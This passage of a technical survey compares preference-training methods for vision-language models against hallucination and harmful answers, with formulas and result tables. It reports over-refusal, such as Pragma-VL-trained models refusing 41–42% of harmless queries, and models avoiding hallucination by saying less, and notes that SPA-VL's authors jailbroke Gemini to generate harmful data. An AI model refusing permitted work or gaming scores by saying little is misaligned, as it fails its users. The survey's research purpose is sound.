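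A third term, the anchor, deals with DPO's tendency to let the preferred answer become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x,v)} - \delta\right)$$

With $\delta = 0$, a log-ratio of +1 for the preferred answer costs 0.644 and a log-ratio of −1 costs 0.744.

For Bunny, plain DPO slightly raised the hallucination rate on Object HalBench, from 43.0% to 44.3%, while mDPO cut it to 27.0%. mDPO's rate was 40.3% without the image comparison and 34.3% without the anchor, so the image comparison accounted for most of the reduction.

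The choice of degraded image also matters. A random crop of up to 20% of the original gave the best result. Replacing the image with an unrelated one gave 40.7%, probably because the model can detect such a mismatch without using the image's details.

### Later changes to DPO

*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) combined the image comparison with finer feedback on the text. Its loss gives extra weight to the segments that differ between the two answers, much as RLHF-V does, and adds a term that compares the model with its reference copy token by token. The degraded image is made by adding heavy random noise to the original. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, plain DPO reduced the Object HalBench rate from 14.1% to 11.0%, and CHiP reduced it to 4.9%. The rate was 9.2% without the image comparison and 9.8% without either of the finer text terms, so the full gain needed both kinds of feedback.

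In their tests, the version of Muffin already tuned on VQAv2 had a hallucination rate of 21.5%, far below the 50.5% that the RLHF-V experiments started from. Measurements by different groups are not strictly comparable, but SFT probably accounts for most of RLHF-V's reported drop on this benchmark.

*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduces symmetric preference optimization, or SymMPO, to address a mathematical problem with the image loss. The constant $Z$ cancels in DPO only when both terms have the same image. The two terms of the image loss have different images, but mDPO and CHiP still omit $Z$. SymMPO pairs each image with a similar one that has its own correct answer. For each image, it treats that image's answer as preferred and the other image's answer as rejected, so both terms in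 each comparison have the same image.

This makes a preference based on wording alone useless. If the model favours one answer by a margin of 0.3 whatever the picture, its loss is 0.554 for one image and 0.854 for the other. The total, 1.408, is higher than the 1.386 it had before training. SymMPO also keeps the ordinary DPO term and an anchor, and penalises any difference between the two margins.

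The second image can be a counterfactual, showing a scene where a different answer would be true. Liu and colleagues tried this by giving LLaVA's captions to an image generator, so an object that LLaVA had hallucinated could appear in the generated image. Generated images, noisy images and similar real photographs all worked better than black or cropped images.

Yang and colleagues identify a different weakness. In many datasets, a stronger model writes the preferred answer, which the model in training would almost never produce. Such data are called off-policy, while on-policy data are answers the model is reasonably likely to give. DPO can end up giving very little weight to an off-policy answer long before the model is likely to write it. For example, if training makes each token of a 100-token corrected answer 1.35 times as likely, a log-ratio of 0.3, the log-ratio of the whole answer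 is 30. At $\beta = 0.1$, with the rejected answer unchanged, the margin is 3 and the weight on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.047, but the probability of a token that started at 1 in 1,000 has risen only to about 1 in 740.

The paper also makes the stronger claim that DPO can never learn strictly off-policy answers. That holds only if their probability is effectively zero, but language models give every token some probability. Still, the measurements support the weaker claim, since the probabilities of 200 heavily corrected answers hardly changed after plain DPO.

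OPA-DPO first uses SFT to make the corrected answers more likely, then runs DPO on the resulting model, with an image comparison and anchors like mDPO's. With 4,800 examples, SFT alone cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench rate from 55.7% to 28.0%. Preference training alone cut it to 23.0%, and the two together cut it to 13.0%. RLAIF-V had already suggested that preference training works better with answers the model is likely to produce. In a smaller experiment, replacing the model's own preferred answers with human-written ones raised the rate from 10.1% to 25.7%, even though the human answers were more accurate.

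The most recent variant is context-calibrated DPO, or C²-DPO. In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that include a correct description of the image with the question. They measured how much more strongly a model preferred the right answer with this description than without it, and found that the difference was close to zero after ordinary DPO. C²-DPO adds a loss that rewards a larger difference, plus a DPO term for the input without the description. In the main experiments, both inputs include the image, so the method trains the model to use the added text, and the experiments do not directly test whether it uses the image.

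### How much the changes gain

These are the shares of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object, in percent:

| Method | Base model | Before | DPO baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO | Bunny-3B | 43.0 | 44.3 | 27.0 |
| mDPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.7 | 49.0 | 35.7 |
| CHiP | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 14.1 | 11.0 | 4.9 |
| CHiP | Muffin-13B, tuned on VQAv2 | 21.5 | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| OPA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.7 | 23.0* | 13.0 |
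| SymMPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.5 | 12.9 | 19.5 |
| C²-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.7 | 27.4 | 4.8 |
| C²-DPO | Qwen2-VL-2B | 16.1 | 6.0 | 1.6 |

*OPA-DPO without its SFT step.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, plain DPO ended at 49.0% in one study and 12.9% in another, a 36-point difference that is larger than any new method's gain over its own baseline. The studies use different preference data and training settings, so a lower number in the last column is not enough to conclude that one loss is better than another.

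SymMPO was the only method here that did worse than plain DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that their machine-written captions lacked fine visual detail and so added noise to the training pairs. But plain DPO learned from the same captions, so noise alone doesn't explain why DPO did better.

The C²-DPO rows overstate the benefit of the new loss, because the DPO baseline was trained without the descriptions. Ordinary DPO trained with the descriptions, called C-DPO, reached 5.9% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 2.5% on Qwen2-VL-2B. The 36% reduction that Ko and colleagues highlight is the drop from 2.5% to 1.6%, which would be about three descriptions in a test of 300.

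### Misleading questions, fine detail and newer models

Yu and colleagues noted in RLAIF-V that models had mostly stopped describing common objects that aren't in the image, the main error these benchmarks count. HallusionBench is a harder test, with 1,129 questions involving visual illusions and false cues that can lead a model to answer without properly using the image.

Results here are mixed. Liu and colleagues retested RLAIF-V and measured an overall accuracy of 36.8%, against 41.7% for the untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B. Ko and colleagues report a larger fall, from 46.9% to 35.4%. RLAIF-V rarely invents objects in a description, but it is therefore easier to mislead with a question than the untrained model. Plain DPO on the SymMPO data also lowered accuracy, though only to 40.2%, while SymMPO raised it to 44.3%. This comparison is the best argument for SymMPO, since both runs used the same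 model and prompts. Object HalBench results alone would not show this advantage.

Training against hallucination does not always reduce accuracy. Fu and colleagues measured a rise in LLaVA-1.6-7B's accuracy from 51.6% to 56.6% with plain DPO and to 58.5% with CHiP. C²-DPO barely changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy, which was 47.0% after training.

The gain was larger on questions with false premises, but MMHal-Bench has only 12 of these, which ask about something absent from the picture. Bunny's average grade on them rose from 0.83 to 1.50 with DPO and to 4.17 with mDPO. Its grade on the 12 questions about attributes such as colour fell from 3.92 to 3.08 after mDPO.

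The human evaluation of RLHF-V gives finer detail because it sorts hallucinations by type. After SFT on VQAv2, 17.1% of Muffin's answers had a position error and 17.1% had a number error. With the preference training, these fell to 7.5% and 14.4%, so people's corrections reduced position errors much more than number errors. The ability to read text in images hardly changed in the C²-DPO experiments. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 58.2% on TextVQA, which tests this ability, before training, after plain DPO and after C²-DPO. RLAIF-V scored 55.1%.

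The newest base model in these experiments is Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from 2024, and its results show that relying on one benchmark can be misleading. Plain DPO cut its Object HalBench rate from 16.1% to 6.0% but raised its hallucination score on AMBER from 35.5 to 39.9. C²-DPO lowered both, to 1.6% on Object HalBench and 16.1 on AMBER. Larger and more recent models start with better vision and have usually been through several rounds of post-training, so the same data would probably help them no more than it helped LLaVA-1.5.

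### Saying less and admitting ignorance

A model can also avoid hallucinations by leaving things out. AMBER measures coverage, the share of an image's labelled objects that a description mentions. Coverage fell from 51.6% to 47.9% with OPA-DPO, from 61.0% to 57.8% with CHiP on LLaVA-1.6-7B, and from 75.6% to 67.4% with mDPO on Bunny. These losses are smaller than the drops in hallucination, and someone who uses descriptions to find their way around might accept them, although a missing step or car can matter as much as an invented one.

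The same caution appears in yes/no questions, where the trained model became more reluctant to say yes. On the hardest part of POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, OPA-DPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's precision from 89.1% to 95.6%, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. Because half of the 3,000 questions concern objects that are present, these figures imply that the trained model wrongly confirmed about 3% of the absent objects, down from 10%, and denied 32% of the objects that were there, up from 20%.

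Some scoring rules reward answers that say little. RLAIF-V ranks answers by how few of their claims are rejected, so an answer that makes no claims gets the best possible score. RLAIF-V limited this problem by removing pairs in which the preferred answer was too short, until preferred and dispreferred answers had nearly the same average length. MMHal-Bench has a similar weakness, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. When they added only yes/no questions to LLaVA's SFT data, the MMHal-Bench score rose from 1.3 to 2.0, almost as high as with Fact-RLHF, but the conversation grade fell from 81.0 to 30.4.

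A model that abstains tells the user that it cannot answer, rather than just leaving things out. Sun and colleagues argue that SFT discourages abstention. The people or programs that write the example answers don't know what the model can make out in an image, so imitating those answers teaches it to guess when it cannot see enough. In principle, preference tuning can correct this by ranking an honest "I can't tell" above a wrong guess.

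One of their examples asks for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the motorcycle is parked and nobody is on it. The original LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and the SFT model answered that it was a man. LLaVA-RLHF replied that the image did not give enough information, which is better than a guess but still implies that there is a rider. A model trained on such pairs to abstain could learn the phrase without learning when it applies, just as Bunny learned preferred wording without the images. Training for abstention therefore needs questions where declining is the better answer and similar questions where it is the worse one, and a fair test has to count refusals on both.

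## Training experiments against harmful answers

A model can pass most safety tests by refusing anything that looks risky, much as it can avoid hallucinations by saying little. Training against harmful answers should therefore stop the model from helping with dangerous requests and keep it helping with everything else, but these aims can conflict. The main experiments handle this conflict differently in their preference labels. MM-RLHF and SPA-VL combine both aims in a single judgment, Safe RLHF-V labels them separately, and newer methods let the balance depend on the request.

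### One ranking for every aim

Zhang and colleagues built MM-RLHF from about 10 million examples, which they grouped by image similarity and sampled from every group. This left 29,997 queries: 23,763 about images, 4,235 about video and 1,999 about safety. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open 72B models answered the image and safety queries, and human annotators scored and ranked the answers. Annotators took over eight minutes on average for a question that called for a long answer. The safety queries come partly from VLGuard, an earlier safety dataset, and partly from new material on jailbreaks, violence, hacking, self-injury, privacy and discrimination. The researchers also made 500 images with adversarial noise and paired them with requests for a description.

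The reward model learns from the annotators' scores and from the reasons they gave for them. It writes a critique of an answer, then computes a score from both. The annotators' reasons were often too short to learn from, so GPT-4o expanded them into critiques for training.

In a test of 170 pairs of answers, this reward model picked the better answer 85% of the time, compared with 75% for a version without critiques. On safety pairs it was right only 66% of the time, against 69% without critiques and 72% for GPT-4o. When the researchers supplied critiques based on human annotations, accuracy rose to 93% overall but reached only 69% on safety pairs. The safety percentages fit a sample of about 29 pairs, so the gaps between models amount to one or two pairs. But all of the safety scores are low, given that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

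The reward model's scores then adjust DPO. Standard DPO uses the same $\beta$ for every pair. Zhang and colleagues' version, MM-DPO, raises it when the reward model sees a clear difference between the answers:

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\big(1 + w(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. With the default values $\beta_0 = 0.1$ and $w = k = 0.5$, $\beta$ is 0.1 when $\delta = 0$, 0.120 when $\delta = 1$, and 0.143 when $\delta = 4$, and it cannot exceed 0.15.

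Each pair's gradient is weighted by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. At the start of training, $\Delta$ is 0 and the weight is proportional to $\beta$, so a pair with a margin of 4 has 43% more weight than a pair with no margin. The weight falls as $\Delta$ grows, and it falls sooner when $\beta$ is larger. Once $\Delta$ passes about 11, the pair with a margin of 4 has less weight than the pair with no margin. The rule therefore makes the model learn clear preferences early without pushing them ever further.

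Training on a fifth of the data raised the average score on four benchmarks from 72.2 to 76.5 with MM-DPO and to 74.9 with ordinary DPO. The benchmarks test mathematics, conversation, text reading and charts, so this comparison does not show whether the rule makes answers safer.

### Results row by row

Zhang and colleagues trained three models and tested them on nine measures adapted from MultiTrust and two from VLGuard. These are the main results before and after training, in percent:

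| Test | Better | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | InternVL2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted adversarial images: attack success | Lower | 37.0 → 40.0 | 54.0 → 35.0 | 56.0 → 50.0 |
| Untargeted adversarial images: correct descriptions | Higher | 66.5 → 70.0 | 66.0 → 71.0 | 52.5 → 56.0 |
| Jailbreaks combining text and images: attack success | Lower | 41.2 → 8.3 | 42.2 → 27.7 | 43.2 → 43.2 |
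| Jailbreaks written as pictures of text: attack success | Lower | 5.8 → 0.0 | 26.3 → 35.2 | 10.5 → 7.4 |
| Harmful text with a harmless image: not refused | Lower | 60.4 → 10.6 | 94.4 → 64.2 | 89.0 → 27.1 |
| Harmful image: not refused | Lower | 80.1 → 24.2 | 97.5 → 81.6 | 81.2 → 64.7 |
| Recognising what is risky in a scene | Higher | 82.0 → 76.0 | 65.8 → 67.4 | 49.6 → 58.6 |
| **Average unsafety, as reported** | Lower | **40.2 → 13.9** | **65.4 → 47.1** | **46.6 → 38.9** |

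The average unsafety score covers the six measures where lower is better, including a jailbreak test that has only 18 inputs and is not in the table. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the score fell by 26.3 points, or 65%. Two thirds of that drop came from the VLGuard tests, which count every response except a refusal as unsafe. VLGuard also supplied training material, so these tests are probably closer to the training data than the others.

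None of the safety tests includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, so a model would not lose points for refusing too readily. On WildVision, a benchmark of realistic user questions, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's win rate rose from 15.2% to 37.2%. This rules out blanket refusal, but the model may still refuse borderline questions too often.

Targeted adversarial attacks succeeded on three more images out of 100 after the 7B model was trained on 500 adversarial images. The increase could easily be chance, but one would hope for a decrease after such training. The vision encoder stayed frozen, but the 0.5B model improved greatly on the same test, which suggests that a language model can sometimes learn to compensate for a frozen encoder.

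After training, the 7B model refused far more harmful requests but became worse at recognising risks, judging 30 fewer of 500 images correctly. MultiTrust also found that refusing and recognising danger did not always go together. In this experiment, however, the two smaller models improved on both, so the training does not always force a trade-off.

Truthfulness changed little. On MMHal-Bench, 38.54% of the 7B model's answers contained a hallucination both before and after training, although improvements in other ways raised the average grade from 3.22 to 4.08. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with invented objects fell from 44.0% to 41.7%, a much smaller drop than training aimed at hallucination usually produces.

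Zhang and colleagues state that unsafe behaviour fell by at least 50%, but their averages support this only for the 7B model. The reported reductions are 28% for LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B and 17% for InternVL2-1B. InternVL2-1B's reported average after training seems to be wrong, because its six results average 32.1%, which would make the reduction 31%. In their original abstract, Zhang and colleagues claimed a 60% improvement in safety for the 7B model, but the abstract they published at the ICML 2025 conference doesn't include that figure.

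The results don't include privacy or fairness, although the annotators' ethics scores covered both and 200 training queries dealt with privacy and discrimination. According to the introduction, the safety benchmark measures privacy protection, but the tasks listed in the appendix are limited to adversarial attacks, jailbreaks, risk recognition and harmful content. The study therefore doesn't show whether MM-RLHF improved privacy or fairness.

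### SPA-VL's automated labels

Human ranking is slow, and safety was a small part of MM-RLHF. In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already built a larger dataset entirely about safety, with 100,788 examples and no human labels. They divided harmful content into 53 narrow categories and searched the public image collection LAION-5B with six keywords for each. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision captioned each image and wrote a simple question related to its category. Gemini 1.0 Pro then turned this into a harder question and a harmful statement. Gemini normally avoids such content, so the researchers used a jailbreak to obtain it.

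Twelve models answered the questions. A safety classifier called MD-Judge rated the answers, and the researchers drew each pair from models with different safety ratings so that the two answers would probably differ. GPT-4V chose the better answer in each pair, considering both harmlessness and helpfulness. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, to reduce any bias towards the answer shown first. In samples of 530 pairs for each type of question, people agreed with GPT-4V's choices between 94% and 98% of the time.

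Evaluators can agree on which answer is better even when both are bad. MD-Judge rated 11.7% of SPA-VL's preferred answers unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones. In MM-RLHF, annotators wrote a new answer when all the candidates were bad, but SPA-VL's automated process had no such step. SPA-VL's preferred answers were also longer, averaging 626 characters against 519 for the rejected ones, so a model trained on them could learn to favor longer answers.

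DPO protected LLaVA-1.5-7B much better when it used more training data. MM-SafetyBench combines harmful questions with related pictures, pictures of text or both. On this benchmark, training on 1,000 preference pairs lowered the average attack success rate only from 20.5% to 18.8%, but 5,000 pairs lowered it to 4.5% and 30,000 to 0.6%. On text-only attacks that told the model to start with words of agreement, the success rate fell from 99.8% to zero.

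The variety of the training pairs mattered as well as their number. The same text-only attack still succeeded 65% of the time after training on about 10,000 pairs from the three safest of the 12 models, and 61% of the time with pairs from the least safe models, but only 6.5% of the time with pairs from all 12. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model learns little about what to avoid when both answers in a pair are safe, and little about what to do instead when both are unsafe.

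They also compared training the language model alone with training the projector too. Training the projector made almost no difference on text-only attacks, but it reduced the success rate from 5.4% to 1.2% on attacks that combined a generated picture with a picture of text. This is some evidence that part of the problem lies in how image information reaches the language model.

### Separate labels and a changing penalty

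A combined label cannot record that one answer is more helpful and the other safer. If a user asks how to bypass a lock, for instance, detailed instructions may be more helpful and a warning safer. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) give each pair of answers two labels, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They also mark each answer as safe or unsafe and rate the harm in unsafe answers as minor, moderate or severe.

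Ji and colleagues' dataset, BeaverTails-V, covers 20 kinds of harm. The images come from the search engine Yandex and the questions from an open multimodal model. The researchers wanted the images to matter more than in SPA-VL. Adding the image raised Qwen2-VL-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 4.0% to 10.8% on SPA-VL questions and from 3.6% to 27.6% on BeaverTails-V questions. The labels on the answers appear to come from GPT-4o, although the paper's title refers to human feedback. The researchers describe GPT-4o as equal to human annotators in accuracy.

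Safe RLHF-V trains a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a cost model on the safety labels. Unlike an ordinary reward model, the cost model needs a score that means "acceptable", because the method sets a limit on cost. Its loss therefore adds a classification term to the usual comparison:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - k\big[\log\sigma(s_w C(y_w)) + \log\sigma(s_l C(y_l))\big]$$

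Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer, and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. A cost of 2 adds 0.127 to the classification loss if the answer is unsafe and 2.127 if it is safe. Training therefore pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and the costs of safe answers below it.

The language model then has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its cost at or below the limit. A Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, turns this into a single objective, reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Training also updates $\lambda$ as it goes:

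$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{proj}_{[0,\,\nu_{\max}]}\big[\lambda - \alpha(b - J_C)\big]$$

$J_C$ is the model's average cost, $b$ is the limit, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection keeps $\lambda$ between zero and a ceiling $\nu_{\max}$. When the average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harmful answers are penalized more heavily. When it is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

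Suppose a detailed harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a cautious answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the harmful answer scores $3 - 1 = 2$ and the cautious one $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, so training favours the harmful one. If the average cost is 2, with $b = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the update raises $\lambda$ to 0.7. The harmful answer then scores 1.6 and the cautious one 1.7, so training favours the cautious one.

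Without the ceiling on $\lambda$, training could collapse. Ji and colleagues tried fixed values of $\lambda$, but the results depended heavily on the value chosen, and some values led to gibberish. When $\lambda$ changed during training, win rates were about 70% for both qualities, whatever its starting value.

However, the constraint is weaker than the stated goal that no answer to any request should exceed the limit. The update uses a moving average of the cost, so very safe answers to some requests can offset harmful answers to others.

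### Gains on both measures

Ji and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare each trained model with the same model before training, so a win rate of 0.5 means no change. On five benchmarks, LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with Safe RLHF-V had win rates of 0.58 to 0.85 for safety and 0.61 to 0.81 for helpfulness. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B also improved on both measures in every benchmark.

Training for helpfulness or safety alone gave much less balanced results. On BeaverTails-V, DPO with only the helpfulness labels reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's safety win rate to 0.235. Reinforcement learning with only the safety labels raised it to 0.957, compared with 0.579 for Safe RLHF-V. The reason to choose Safe RLHF-V is therefore its helpfulness win rate of 0.770 on the same questions. A developer who cared only about preventing harm would choose the safety-only version.

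The abstract of *Safe RLHF-V* reports gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. These figures appear to be relative to the starting win rate of 0.5, which would give the trained model a win rate of about 0.67. They do not mean that the model gave 34% fewer harmful answers.

Some of the measured safety gain may come from more detailed explanations in refusals. Under the judge's instructions, a plain refusal scores zero for both helpfulness and harmlessness, on a scale from −3 to 3, while a refusal with a detailed explanation can score higher on both. In one example, a user asks how to coerce colleagues without anyone noticing. The original model declined in a single sentence, and the trained model explained why this would be wrong and suggested honest ways to influence people. GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer safer, although neither answer helped with the coercion.

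Beaver-Guard-V, a separate model trained on the same labels, checks requests and answers. If it flags an answer, the main model writes another. On the BeaverTails-V test set, the version trained with severity labels classified 85% of cases correctly and wrongly flagged 20% of the safe ones, compared with 64% and 71% for Meta's Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision. It was also the more accurate of the two on questions from SPA-VL and MM-SafetyBench. A simpler version that learned only "safe" and "unsafe" wrongly flagged 47% of safe cases, so the severity labels helped considerably.

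Ji and colleagues report that up to five rounds of filtering and rewriting improved the safety of the guarded models by an average of 40.9%. The method leaves the main model unchanged, so the protection disappears if someone runs the model without the guard. Each extra round also takes time, and a guard that flags one safe answer in five will often trigger unnecessary rewrites.

### A balance that depends on the request

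A request can be harmful even when its picture and text are each harmless on their own. For example, a user might share a photograph from the edge of a cliff and ask how to pose for a more dramatic picture, and the obvious answer could get someone killed. Researchers call this an implicit risk. SIUO and MSSBench are two benchmarks that test for it.

*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed balance between safety and helpfulness fails because the model needs to be cautious about some ordinary-looking requests and helpful with the rest. In its training data, GPT-4o scores each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness from −2 to 2 and also sets the weight of each score for that request. For example, an answer that scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness would beat one that scores 0 and 2 if only helpfulness counted (2 to 0), but would lose to it if the weights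 were equal (0.5 to 1).

Unlike MM-RLHF and SPA-VL, Pragma-VL also trains the vision encoder. A preliminary stage moves images with the same level of risk closer together in the encoder's vector space, and SFT then teaches the model to describe the risks in an image. The last stage uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to a request, a reward model predicts the weighted score of each, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

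Wen and colleagues compared the result with earlier methods on two base models. The table gives attack success on MM-SafetyBench and the share of safe answers on SIUO, in percent:

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B: attack success | LLaVA-1.5-7B: SIUO safe | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: attack success | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: SIUO safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 14.4 | 48.8 | 38.8 |
| DPO on SPA-VL | 44.4 | 36.5 | 48.2 | 36.7 |
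| DPO on MM-RLHF | 46.9 | 38.0 | 35.6 | 51.8 |
| Safe RLHF-V, reproduced | 48.6 | 47.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| DPO on Pragma-VL's data | 43.4 | 44.9 | 36.8 | 59.0 |
| Pragma-VL | 31.7 | 55.4 | 31.7 | 63.5 |

Pragma-VL has the best result in every column, but much of the gain comes from its training data. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, plain DPO on the same data achieved about four fifths of the improvement on SIUO. The full method had a clearer advantage in helpfulness, where GPT-4o preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 87% of SPA-VL's helpfulness questions, compared with 52% for DPO. Removing the encoder stage lowered the harmlessness win rate on SPA-VL from 88% to 72% and raised attack success from 31.7% to 37.7%, but it lowered SIUO safety by only 1.6 points.

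The table also shows that results from LLaVA-1.5 can carry over poorly to a newer model. Training on SPA-VL improved LLaVA-1.5-7B on both tests but barely changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores. Helpfulness rose for LLaVA-1.5-7B and fell for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On SPA-VL's helpfulness questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B beat its original version 73% of the time after training on SPA-VL and 63% after training on MM-RLHF, compared with 27% and 20% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

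For SPA-VL, a likely reason is that many of its answers came from models weaker than Qwen2.5-VL, so even a preferred answer could be worse than Qwen2.5-VL's own. That doesn't explain the MM-RLHF result, since GPT-4o and other strong models wrote its answers. Wen and colleagues ran these comparisons to evaluate their own method and may not have tuned the other methods as carefully.

Pragma-VL's high scores also came with frequent refusals of harmless requests, which its own tests did not reveal. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) found by keyword search that Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 41–42% of harmless VLGuard queries after Pragma-VL training, compared with 7% after SFT on 1,400 purpose-built examples. Wen and colleagues did check whether answers were useful, and 95% passed on SIUO. But SIUO's questions all involve a danger, so a high pass rate there is little evidence of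 how the model treats safe requests.

### Learning from the user's likely intent

Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, take on over-refusal more directly. Their method gives a model extra information about a request during training and removes it afterwards. Two copies of Qwen3-VL-4B take part. The teacher, whose weights are frozen, sees the image, the request and a note about what the user probably wants. The student sees only the image and the request, and writes an answer. At each token, training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's:

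$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_t \,\|\, p_t\big)$$

$L$ is the length of the answer, and $q_t$ and $p_t$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token after the same partial answer. The student gets a correction at every token, whereas a preference label shows only which whole answer is better. The student wrote the text being corrected, so the data are on-policy.

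The notes have to be accurate. When Deng and colleagues gave the teacher intent notes from an existing dataset, the share of answers that opened with a refusal rose from 12.9% to 45.0%. Many of those notes contained guesses about bad motives that neither the picture nor the text supported. The researchers therefore built a process that lists the visible evidence, combines it with the wording of the request, and leaves open any question the evidence does not answer. The process excludes safety labels and instructions to refuse. With the new notes, the refusal rate was 12.1%.

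Training used 1,447 safety examples and 2,500 ordinary conversations. Deng and colleagues measured joint success, which requires an answer to get the top safety grade and at least 2 out of 3 for helpfulness from an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. Results are in percent:

| Test | Untrained | SFT on VLGuard | SPA-VL | Same method, no notes | With intent notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIUO and HoliSafe (mostly implicit risks) | 43.9 | 40.8 | 50.3 | 46.1 | 53.5 |
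| BeaverTails-V | 31.0 | 8.5 | 44.0 | 39.3 | 49.0 |
| MSSBench (implicit risks) | 39.0 | 32.5 | 35.5 | 36.5 | 39.0 |
| MOSSBench (harmless but risky-looking) | 29.3 | 8.0 | 36.3 | 30.0 | 37.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 30.3 | 0.3 | 32.3 | 26.1 | 34.1 |

The method improved on the untrained model in four of the five groups and matched it on MSSBench. The quality of the notes mattered greatly on MOSSBench, the most relevant test of over-refusal, where training with the older, speculative notes reduced joint success to 12.6%. When the researchers gave the teacher good notes from other requests, the result on SIUO and HoliSafe was 43.6%, no better than without training, so the gain came from information about the particular request.

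SPA-VL did better here than in Wen and colleagues' tests, improving Qwen3-VL-4B in four of the five groups. It came within a point of the intent method on MOSSBench but trailed further in general ability. SPA-VL lowered the model's average on two general benchmarks from 53.3 to 50.0, while the intent method raised it slightly to 54.5. When the intent method was used without the ordinary conversations, the average dropped to 46.1, although most of the safety gain remained.

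Joint success is a strict measure. Deng and colleagues' judge rewards safe alternatives and careful explanations, so a model that only refuses fails even when refusing is reasonable. This is probably why SFT on VLGuard scored 0.3% on MM-SafetyBench, which consists of harmful requests. Many developers would be satisfied with a short refusal when a user asks for help building a weapon. The measure is more useful for ambiguous requests, where a refusal can leave someone without the warning they needed.

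## Eight mitigation methods compared on one base model

Most training experiments measure only the one or two aspects of trustworthiness they are meant to improve. For MultiTrust-X, Zhang and colleagues applied eight existing methods to LLaVA-1.5-7B and scored each version on all ten sub-aspects. Two of the methods, RLAIF-V and SPA-VL, are forms of preference tuning, and the other six show what a developer can achieve without it.

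### How the methods work

RLAIF-V and SPA-VL both train on pairs of answers that AI models have judged. The RLAIF-V pairs are about invented details, and the SPA-VL pairs are about harmful content.

Visual contrastive decoding also targets hallucination, but without changing the model's weights. For each new word, the model scores the possible continuations twice, once with the real image and once with a corrupted copy. The method favours words whose score depends on the real image. If "sink" scores as highly with a badly corrupted photograph of a kitchen as with the original, the word probably comes from patterns in the training data rather than from the image, and contrastive decoding makes it less likely.

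FARE and SimCLIP replace the vision encoder with one that resists adversarial noise. As Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *AdPO*, describe it, FARE trains the encoder to give an attacked image almost the same vectors as the clean one. The objective can be written as

$$\min_{\phi}\; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(x') - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ is the altered one, $\phi$ is the encoder being trained and $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is a frozen copy of the original. The inner step searches for the most damaging change that moves no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$, and the outer step adjusts the encoder to undo the damage. Neither step needs labels. SimCLIP has the same aim, but it passes both versions of the image through one encoder and trains it to make the two outputs similar.

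VLGuard is a dataset of about 2,000 safety examples, most of them answered with a refusal. Developers use it for SFT, mixed here with 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's training data.

ECSO and ETA work while the model is in use. With ECSO, the model checks its own draft for harm. If the draft fails, ECSO replaces the image with a written description and the model answers again from text alone. The method relies on refusals working better on text. *MMAligner* (2026) found that the average rate at which four open models refused unsafe requests dropped by 31.61% when the requests came with images, although the models had identified what the user wanted. ETA checks whether an answer is safe and, if it isn't, steers the model towards a safer one.

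### The scores

Higher is better in every row:

| Sub-aspect | LLaVA-1.5-7B | RLAIF-V | Contrastive decoding | FARE | SimCLIP | VLGuard | SPA-VL | ECSO | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness: inherent deficiency | 54.1 | 50.4 | 52.6 | 45.6 | 45.3 | 48.0 | 48.1 | 51.9 | 51.1 |
| Truthfulness: misguided mistakes | 48.4 | 38.4 | 39.8 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 38.4 | 39.0 |
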